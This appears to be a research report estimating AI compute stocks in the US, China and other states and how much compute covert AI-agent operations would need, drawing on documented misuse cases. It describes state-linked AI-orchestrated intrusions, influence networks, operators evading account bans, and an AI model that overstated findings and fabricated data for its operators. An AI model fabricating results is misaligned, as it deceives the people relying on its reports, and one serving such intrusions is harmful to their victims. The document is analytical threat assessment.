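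These quantities are modest for a whole industry but very large for a secret operation. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two leading AI supercomputers. However, 12,000 H100e is enough to run 100,000 agents, and that is less than 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Huawei's output

Because the United States restricts which AI chips China can buy, growth in China's compute depends increasingly on Huawei. Over the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

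In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It forecasts that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a chip's processor. China makes little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. Half of the chips in the 2026 forecast are therefore 950PRs, which probably use slower memory and are meant for processing prompts. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, which have half the H100's 8-bit speed but slightly more memory bandwidth.

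This mix suits agents better than training, since an operator could process prompts on 950PRs and generate responses on 950DTs or 910Cs. But the software for Huawei's chips is much less mature than Nvidia's, so real output would probably be lower than the specifications suggest.

Even so, 880,000 H100e would raise the total in China from 1.8 million to about 2.7 million by the end of 2026, before counting that year's smuggling, legal imports and chips from other Chinese makers. Imports could be the largest single addition. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

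### The official totals

Chinese agencies measure the country's AI compute in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations a second. The total reached 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2,185 by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The government wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

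How many H100e these totals represent depends on whether they count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but half as many 16-bit operations. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and specifies 16-bit operations. If the later totals also count 16-bit operations, China had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 2.2 million in mid-2026. If they count 8-bit operations, both numbers are half as large.

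The 16-bit reading fits better because it is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside the country. Smuggled chips, which their owners may not report, could explain some of the remaining difference. The official total presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would explain why it is so far below 2.8 million.

The official figures may not form a consistent series, though. They imply that capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 800,000 H100e at 16 bits. Huawei made 800,000 chips in all of 2025, each equivalent to at most 0.77 H100e. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers might account for the rest, as might a change in counting, since two different agencies published the latest totals. Other official targets use a different unit. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a goal of 300 EFLOPS of 32-bit operations for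 2025, a precision more common in scientific computing.

A third approach, which applies Epoch AI's 10% share for China to a world total of 44 million H100e, gives a higher estimate of 4.4 million. Some of the gap must come from uncertainty in the world total, since 10% of the earlier figure of 20 million would be 2 million, in line with the other counts. Public lists of individual data centres can't resolve the difference because, as Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn, they include only verified Chinese systems and so give a lower bound. China probably had between 2 and 4 million H100e on its own soil in mid-2026.

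### Shortage and idle chips side by side

A few million H100e have not been enough for China's AI companies. In March 2026 the heads of several of them discussed the problem at a forum in Beijing, according to Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026). By April the companies were rationing their services, as Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes:

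- Zhipu, a model developer, had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January, and later raised prices.
- Alibaba's cloud division stopped selling its basic coding package. The more expensive one often sold out.
- ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu set periodic quotas on their cloud services.
- Alibaba's model unit had suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival to free chips for its AI models.

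Agents caused much of the shortage. Zhipu's chief executive said that agent software needs tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. A covert agent operation would therefore compete with commercial agents, the industry's fastest-growing product, for the same kind of capacity.

Yet Liang, in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported in July that lower-grade capacity sat underused while advanced capacity was scarce. Politics partly explains this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without asking whether anyone needed them. Government agencies and state-owned companies also tend to keep their own servers rather than use a shared cloud, which scatters the chips among many small sites.

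Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many AI chips are idle. China's industry ministry reports that 71.4% of the country's computing capacity is in use, but this figure covers all kinds of computing facilities. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate assumes 20% utilization for AI chips.

The Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, calls for a national computing network to pool this capacity and send work to data centres with room for it. The first part of this network may already exist, since the ministry announced in September that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Moving work between sites with different chips and software is much harder than monitoring them.

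Idle chips in scattered sites are of little use for training a leading model, which needs many thousands of chips in constant communication. Agents are much easier to spread out, because a group of a dozen chips can run them without communicating with other groups. Older chips can run far fewer sessions each, but a secret service could still split an operation across several dozen half-empty data centres. If 5% of the 1.8 million H100e in China were idle, that would be 90,000 H100e, more than the high estimate of what 100,000 agents would need.

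The shortage is also partly Beijing's choice. The United States now permits sales of the H200 to approved Chinese companies, but Beijing has held back large imports to avoid depending on American technology. Several internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add a third to ChinaTalk's in-country total. Beijing evidently does not regard the shortage as an emergency, since it has left those chips in storage.

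### Who owns the chips, and who gets them first

Nearly all of these figures count the chips located in a country or owned by its companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its Chinese category covers companies based in China and does not imply government ownership. In the United States, five companies own most of the chips and rent many of them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own little of the compute they use. A spy agency in either country directly controls only the chips in its own data centres and has to buy, borrow or requisition any others.

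The Chinese state already has ways to obtain and direct commercial compute. The Five-Year Plan supports government purchases of computing services. Beijing decides which companies may import H200s, and has reportedly told them to use the chips for training and to prioritize Chinese processors for running models. A government that directs the use of companies' chips this closely could presumably reserve some for an intelligence service. This is an inference from how Beijing treats the industry in general, since no public document shows a security service getting priority access to compute.

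A state that takes these chips for covert operations gives up the other work they would have done. Running 100,000 intrusion agents for 28 days in the central case takes about 8 million H100e-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million H800-hours for training its V3 model, so the operation would use about as much chip time as three such training runs. That is about 2.7% of the training that ChinaTalk estimates China does in a year. Running 10,000 agents would take less than a third of the chip time of one run. In the high case, 100,000 agents would use as much as 20 runs, which a developer would notice.

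The kind of chip a state diverts to covert operations matters as much as the number of hours it uses. Chinese developers need the country's best chips for training, so diverting those slows down the next model. Using an underused H20 or Ascend chip instead has almost no effect on the industry.

An agency that can borrow chips for a month has a huge advantage over one that must buy them, unless the buyer expects to use them for years. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China in October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. The central case for 10,000 agents needs about 470 GB300s. At the Blackwell price, 59 servers with eight chips each would cost about 1.2 billion yuan, or well over $150 million. Renting the same chips for four weeks would cost about $1.5 million at the rates assumed earlier.

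American companies are short of chips as well. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute this year. Such a shortage raises prices and makes customers wait, but it displaces the least valuable uses first, and an intelligence service's work on an important target is unlikely to be one of them. The shortage is more likely to limit the service if it has hundreds of such targets, or if it wants the same advanced chips as the companies on which the government's AI ambitions depend.

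### The share that an operation would take

The table shows the chip counts for intrusion agents as a share of each stock, with the high cases in brackets. The last two rows are hypothetical states.

| Stock | H100e | 10,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mid-2026 | 32 million | 0.004% (0.03%) | 0.04% (0.3%) |
| China, chips in the country, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 0.07% (0.5%) | 0.7% (4.6%) |
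| United Kingdom, very rough | 120,000 | 1% (7%) | 10% (69%) |
| Germany, very rough | 51,000 | 2% (16%) | 24% (163%) |
| A state with 10,000 H100e | 10,000 | 12% (83%) | 120% (830%) |
| A state with 1,000 H100e | 1,000 | 120% (830%) | 1,200% (8,300%) |

The agents would use a trivial share of US compute in every case, and no plausible error in the estimate of the US stock would change that. In China, 10,000 agents would use a trivial share and 100,000 a small one. If China's stock were 1 million H100e, roughly the lowest reading of the official totals, the central estimate of the share used by 100,000 agents would rise to only 1.2%.

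The central counts are for Blackwell chips, and China has few of them. Running 100,000 agents on H100s might take 108,000 chips, or 6% of the chips in China, if the only available comparison between H100s and Blackwell chips holds for this model.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. In the central case, 100,000 agents would take up 15% of it. In the high case, or on chips as old as the H100, they would need more than the whole site. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7% of its capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e.

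An operation of 100,000 agents looks larger still when compared with the compute that security agencies already use. ChinaTalk guesses that 45,000 H100e go to surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI in China. The operation would need about a quarter of that in the central case and nearly twice the full amount in the high case. Ten thousand agents would need less than 3% in the central case. A Chinese agency could run 10,000 agents without asking others for chips, but 100,000 might force it to go to the companies or put other work aside.

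The British and German figures come from Voronoi, a data graphics site, and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The same page lists 79 million H100e for the top ten countries, far more than the world had, so it probably includes planned data centres. It also converts that total to 79 exaflops, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand. If the British and German figures are anywhere near right, either country could spare the compute for 10,000 agents, but 100,000 would need chips that companies and universities were using.

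National shares of AI compute give only a loose upper limit on what Russia, Iran and North Korea have. All countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of the world's AI compute, and much of that is in Europe, the Gulf and Asian states friendly to Washington. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier survey, attributed only about a tenth of the performance in its dataset to countries other than the United States and China. American export controls also cover Russia, North Korea and countries under arms embargoes, as Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, so none of the three can openly buy the best chips.

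We can't tell from these figures whether such a state has 1,000 H100e or 20,000, and the answer depends on which. To run 10,000 agents on no more than a tenth of its chips, a state would need 12,000 H100e of modern hardware. If it used all its chips for agents, a state with 1,000 H100e of Blackwell chips (about 400 chips) could run about 8,000 agents, and a state with 1,000 H100s could run about 900.

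Smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers with quantities of this size. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a broker who arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million. If those were H100s, they could run about 2,200 intrusion agents. The shipments that C4ADS traced were worth $268,000 each on average, about what one eight-chip server cost before the recent price increases. Five such servers could run 100,000 personas like those on the dating apps. A poor and isolated state could therefore afford a large network of fake personas, but thousands of intrusion agents might use every advanced chip it owns.

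## How large have the known operations been, and what limited them?

No publicly known operation has used anywhere near thousands of intrusion agents. The published counts for intrusions possibly linked to a state are eight agents at once in one case and thirteen in another. The largest political network of fake accounts that Anthropic describes has about a thousand accounts. A state with only 1,000 H100s would have enough compute to run any of these operations on an open-weight model.

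### Intrusions

Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign against roughly 30 targets in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, but doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the sponsor. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, when to move from scouting a network to breaking in, and what data to take.

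Anthropic reports thousands of requests at the peak, at several per second, but doesn't give the number of agents. Each intrusion agent in the 5,000-agent estimate makes a request about every 18 seconds. At that rate, about 180 agents would make ten requests a second, and they would need nine GB300s.

The July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems has more precise figures, because the Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive with 1,395 of the operation's files. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves over about four days. They compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then targeted government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but it's unclear how far they got. Lagonsin writes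 that they moved into these organisations, while the passage from Dream's research in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* mentions only scanning.

Dream inferred from the language in the files that the operator spoke Chinese, but has not tied the operation to a state or known group. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* calls the operators "suspected state-linked", a stronger claim than Dream's evidence supports.

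Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, the source of the dating-app figures, describes two more espionage cases. In one, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule without supervision, collecting material such as American military contract postings. Other agents scouted foreign government networks and searched security products for unknown flaws. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lead agent could divide a task among many subagents, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

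The operators probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it names no agency. Students might leave much the same traces whether they were working for a security service or building a portfolio.

The link to a state is stronger for GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds breach. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Agents handled much of the work, from finding targets' email systems to sorting the stolen files. A person made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mostly to refine the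 workflows. Anthropic again does not say how many agents the operators used.

Artex is a tool that many groups use, so it has no single size. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 for testing computer defences. It coordinates AI agents but has no model of its own. Attackers have used it since at least August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up work they were already doing. They include the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet.

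In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used the AI tool Artex to breach several American agencies. Officials were "quite confident" about one break-in (Inquisitr, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI*, 2026), which affected an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Some officials and experts also thought it likely that China-linked hackers had used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026).

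Nobody has published the number of agents, the duration or the amount of data taken, and the Times couldn't tell how significant the breaches were. The officials said AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

Early figures for Artex attacks can be too high. The FBI's notice describes an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning the separate accounts of the customers' own clients. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version in which the attack had led only to attempted sign-ins to those accounts.

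### Influence operations

Anthropic rates most of the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to Six. The operations with the most fake accounts did not reach the most people:

| Operation | Size | Who ran it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | A technology company in Istanbul | Two |
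| Fake local news sites | About 70 sites and 320 accounts | A French advertising agency | Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake accounts | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three |
| Iranian propaganda | Three Claude users, one of them at a centre with dozens of activists | State propaganda institutions | Three |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic | One Claude user and a radio station | A Russian state-directed operation | Four |

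The Malaysian platform was a commercial product that used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators wanted a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. They also set out to generate a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Their dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify these figures.

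Claude had a different role in the Iranian and Russian cases, where the institutions already had staff and outlets. The Iranian users used it to write campaign plans, manuals and target lists, and to turn official bulletins into posts in six languages. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used it to write scripts for a daily radio operation and employment contracts for the staff. Four more users supplied articles and captions to Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT. One post that Anthropic traced from Claude to publication had about 2,000 views.

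### How the sizes compare with the estimates

The table compares the cases that have usable numbers with the central estimate for 5,000 intrusion agents. The comparison assumes that the agents in these cases run DeepSeek V4 Pro and work at the same rate as those in the estimate, and that the Malaysian accounts are as active as the dating-app personas.

| Operation | Targets | Duration | Agents at once | GB300s |
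|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | Not published | About 180, at ten requests a second | 9 |
| Taiwan | Government and connected organisations | 4 days | Up to 8 | Less than 1 |
| GTG-10007, collection only | Public websites | Not published | 13 | Less than 1 |
| Malaysian platform | 222 constituencies | Not published | 1,000 accounts, mostly idle | Less than 1 |
| Estimate | Not specified | 28 days | 5,000 | 234 |

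Merely holding the model in memory takes three or four chips, so most of these operations would have left their hardware nearly idle.

Eight agents working for four days put in at most 768 agent-hours. The 5,000 agents would put in 3.4 million, over 4,000 times as many. The Taiwanese operation would have cost less than $9,000 at Opus 5 list prices, and it probably cost far less because its operators used open models. It also took far less than the 10,000 hours assumed earlier for an intrusion into a well-defended government network, but this network was not well defended. The agents exploited known kinds of weakness, including predictable passwords, and didn't need any undisclosed flaws.

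Producing text takes even less compute. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles. If each ran to 1,000 words, one H800 could write them all in about two hours at DeepSeek's 2025 rate, or in less than a day if every article went through ten drafts.

State surveillance can use just as little compute. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious affairs, in which a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. That used to take many teams of analysts. If the office completed 5,000 investigations in a month and each took a million tokens, it would use about half as many tokens as one of the round-the-clock intrusion agents does in that time.

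Criminals and activists with no chips of their own have run operations similar in size to those of groups working for states. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and breached at least 14. A criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. If the number of chips a state owns determined the size of its operations, groups working for China or Russia should have run noticeably larger ones than a lone activist, but the published cases don't show this.

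Only the combined use of Artex might approach the larger estimates. A search of internet scans from June to late November 2026 found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). If each panel had run eight agents at once, the total would have been about 67,000 agents. The true number was surely much lower, because the count covers six months and includes researchers and companies testing their own defences. The panels also belonged to many unconnected users, so the total is weak evidence of what a single state can coordinate.

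### What held the operations down

These reports document several limits, but none mentions a shortage of chips as one. The nearest thing is the FBI's observation that attackers who use Artex mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap.

In the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten months later, the system used against Taiwan had separate agents recheck findings before it treated them as confirmed. This replaces human labour with a small amount of compute. Even if checking doubled the number of tokens, eight agents would still need less than one GB300's capacity.

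Human approval is a more serious constraint on large operations. Anthropic gives two examples from the 2025 campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. That is roughly one minute of human time for every 18 to 30 minutes of AI work.

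At that ratio, 5,000 agents would keep about 170 to 280 reviewers busy at any moment, or 500 to 830 people in three shifts. Renting chips for the agents would cost about $0.7 million for four weeks. Even a large spy agency would find it easier to raise that money than to spare that many people who can judge an intrusion. The staffing estimate would be too high if several agents shared the work in Anthropic's examples, since each review would then cover more agents.

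An operator can also give up some of this control. GTG-10007's collection agents ran unattended, and the agents in Taiwan changed tactics without human direction at each step. But in the cases Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a person directed at every step.

Building a system that needs little supervision takes skilled work too. Dream says that coordinating agents at the level seen in Taiwan "takes more work than 'just' running a model". Its findings suggest that the operation still needed capable people, though fewer of them, and that they did most of their work before the attack began. A senior executive at the firm went further than these findings in saying that "the limit on an operation like this used to be people."

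Limited access to models hindered some operations. Claude isn't available in Iran, so the Iranian users needed foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to open accounts. A propagandist in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 campaign from its sustained activity and spent the next ten days banning accounts as it found them. Claude also refused some requests, including one in the Central African Republic to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

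Access also limited the quality of the models attackers used. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The criminal group that attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid account bans but would still lack the most capable models.

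Large numbers of agents also attract attention. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, explains that Artex doesn't hide its activity by default and that defenders can recognise it by sudden bursts of traffic. Joe Lin, who runs an American offensive cyber company, said that users of such tools gain speed but are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth". More compute would let an attacker try to break into more systems at once, but it would be little help to a spy who wants to stay in a network unnoticed for a year.

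Worthwhile targets may also run short, though the evidence is indirect. GTG-20006 kept returning to Ukrainian officials and drone makers, both of which are limited in number. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so attackers will turn to targets that were not worth attacking before. If so, a state could always find more work for its agents, but that work would become less and less valuable. No published case shows an operation stopping because it ran out of targets. The operation in Taiwan moved from government systems to energy companies within days.

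Influence operations struggled most with finding an audience. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. The widest reach came through radio, television and other state outlets that already had listeners and viewers. More chips would let a state produce more posts but would not bring them readers. The low engagement is partly due to Anthropic shutting down several operations before they could build an audience. Anthropic also has little view of what happens to content after publication.

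### The operations that nobody has reported

Investigators know only about the operations they detected, and what they could see depended on how they detected them. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Dream had the attackers' own archive. Researchers at the security firm Hunt.io uncovered another Chinese campaign through 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen code and operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) lists government targets in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and reports that the operators used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model.

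These methods catch people who use an American company's model or leave their files exposed. They would probably miss a careful agency that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, even though the size of that kind of operation would depend on how many chips the state has. We can infer almost nothing about how many chips a customer has from the size of an operation that runs on Claude.

There are signs of activity that no model provider would see. Recorded Future News obtained leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and potentially for training AI to support them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) mentions the leak but does not give the platform's size.

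Victims would notice a very large, noisy campaign, so it would be harder to hide. By mid-September 2026, reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but Martin writes that a proportionate rise in cyberattacks had "not yet been observed". The lack of such a rise makes it less likely that a state was already running tens of thousands of intrusion agents against ordinary targets. It is much weaker evidence against quiet espionage, and the situation may have changed since then. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes automated campaigns against government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI has not published a count of incidents.

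The nationality of the investigators skews the record too. American and Israeli organisations produced nearly all of these reports, and they mostly accuse China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some of the investigators also sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Anthropic's report is less one-sided than most, since it links one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States, and another to a company that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean.

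None of the reports describes an operation by an American intelligence agency. This is weak evidence that there are none, since an American company would be very unlikely to report its own government's secret operations as misuse. The sample therefore omits the United States, the state with by far the most compute.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that threatened Chinese infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, or describe an incident whose size could be compared with the others. He also did not discuss China's own operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

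The known operations in Taiwan and elsewhere show that a handful of agents can do real damage with very little compute, and undetected cases can't change that. But we can't tell from the record how large the biggest operations are, or whether some states have given up on larger ones for lack of chips.

North Korea can't openly buy the best chips, so it comes closest to a test of whether compute scarcity limits these operations. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) examines how North Korean hacking groups use AI. Microsoft found that adoption was high overall and that three groups had built AI into their entire workflow, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Two other groups have started using Artex. A chip shortage evidently hasn't stopped North Korea from using AI in its operations.

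People still direct those operations, and most of the documented uses need few tokens. Onyx Sleet, for example, created more than 100 tailored phishing documents in August and September, dozens of them within minutes. A single server could generate that many just as quickly. North Korea's compute shortage would start to limit it only if it tried an operation thousands of times larger, and there is no public evidence that it has.

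## Which covert operations would need scarce amounts of compute?

The operations that investigators have uncovered would need only a handful of chips, but a state could attempt much larger operations. Compute is most likely to limit those in which more tokens keep producing more results. These could include searching for unknown flaws in software and encryption, reading intercepted communications in bulk, holding personal conversations with tens of millions of people, and secret AI research. At the sizes assumed here, frontier AI research would strain even China's stock of chips, and live video could take a noticeable share of it. A large state would have enough compute for most of the rest.

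### Searching for unknown flaws

The best-documented price for finding a new cryptographic flaw comes from HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that agents running the Claude Mythos Preview model found and verified a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000 at API prices. The attack lowers the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data. The researcher who supervised the agents wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice.

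According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. If so, a long search with known tools may find flaws in other designs, and compute can be used to run that kind of search.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the HAWK search used. A second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, also cost about $100,000 and used one billion output tokens. If the HAWK search used as many, and Mythos Preview takes as much compute to run as Kimi K3, one search would take about 9,300 H100e-hours, or 155 H100e for 60 hours. Renting the chips would cost about $17,000. A thousand searches a year would occupy about 1,100 H100e, and a hundred thousand searches would occupy 106,000 H100e, about 6% of the chips in China.

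A state probably couldn't find 100,000 cryptographic designs worth attacking, or enough people to check the results. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because the code runs from start to finish, but the AES result took two researchers nearly a month to check. Checking a thousand results like it would take more than 160 person-years.

Searching ordinary software for flaws is cheaper. Anthropic ran a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The searches found several dozen flaws, including a critical one in a run that cost less than $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the $20,000 total is a better guide to the cost of finding such a flaw.

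Any such price goes out of date within months. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a critical browser flaw that generally available models could not find in May 2026. One found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost was $4. Xint sells automated security testing and chose the example, so the decline may not be typical, but even a much slower one would soon make today's estimates too high.

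### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success also rose logarithmically with token budget on narrower tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the larger budget, the average attempt cost around $10 and none cost more than $60.

This curve is the strongest argument that compute limits attackers, because each further gain on a hard target costs twice as much as the one before. Starting from the $100,000 spent on HAWK, ten doublings would raise the cost to about $100 million. At the rates assumed above, that search would use 14,000 H100e for four weeks. Ten more doublings would raise the cost to $100 billion, which no state could spend on one target.

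The same curve also limits the advantage of richer states, because a thousand times as many chips gives only about ten more doublings of compute. The extra doublings help only if the flaw lies within the range they add, which nobody can know before searching.

AISI also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises as agents use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Once it starts rising, an attacker gets more from starting a new attempt than from continuing the same one.

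More tokens help most when agents can check their own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found steady gains in cyber security, programming and mathematics, but on a medical benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. An agent looking for software flaws can test whether a program breaks, while one writing propaganda gets slow and ambiguous feedback. Extra compute is therefore likely to help agents find flaws more than it helps them persuade people.

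Long intrusions don't appear to need scarce compute either. AISI estimates that an agent uses billions of tokens to do a week of skilled human work. If a week takes one billion tokens, and token use stays nearly proportional to human time far beyond the tasks AISI tested, an intrusion requiring 10,000 hours of human work would take roughly 50 to 250 billion tokens. Six to 28 of the round-the-clock agents described earlier would use that many in four weeks, close to the earlier estimate of 30 agents.

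### Many weak attempts or a few strong ones

A state that wants to keep its prompts away from foreign companies will usually have to run an open-weight model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models tested were four to seven months behind closed models. Some gaps in ability are much wider than that suggests. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The scores come from a joint British and American evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

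Can a state make up for a weaker model by running it more often? If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
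| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state can easily make up for a small difference in ability by running a weaker model more times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If those are the true rates, at least one of three attempts with GPT-5.5 would succeed 66% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt with Mythos Preview.

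Low prices also allow more attempts on the same budget. AISI's test runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If each DeepSeek run had only a 1% chance of success, 71 runs would have a 51% chance of at least one success.

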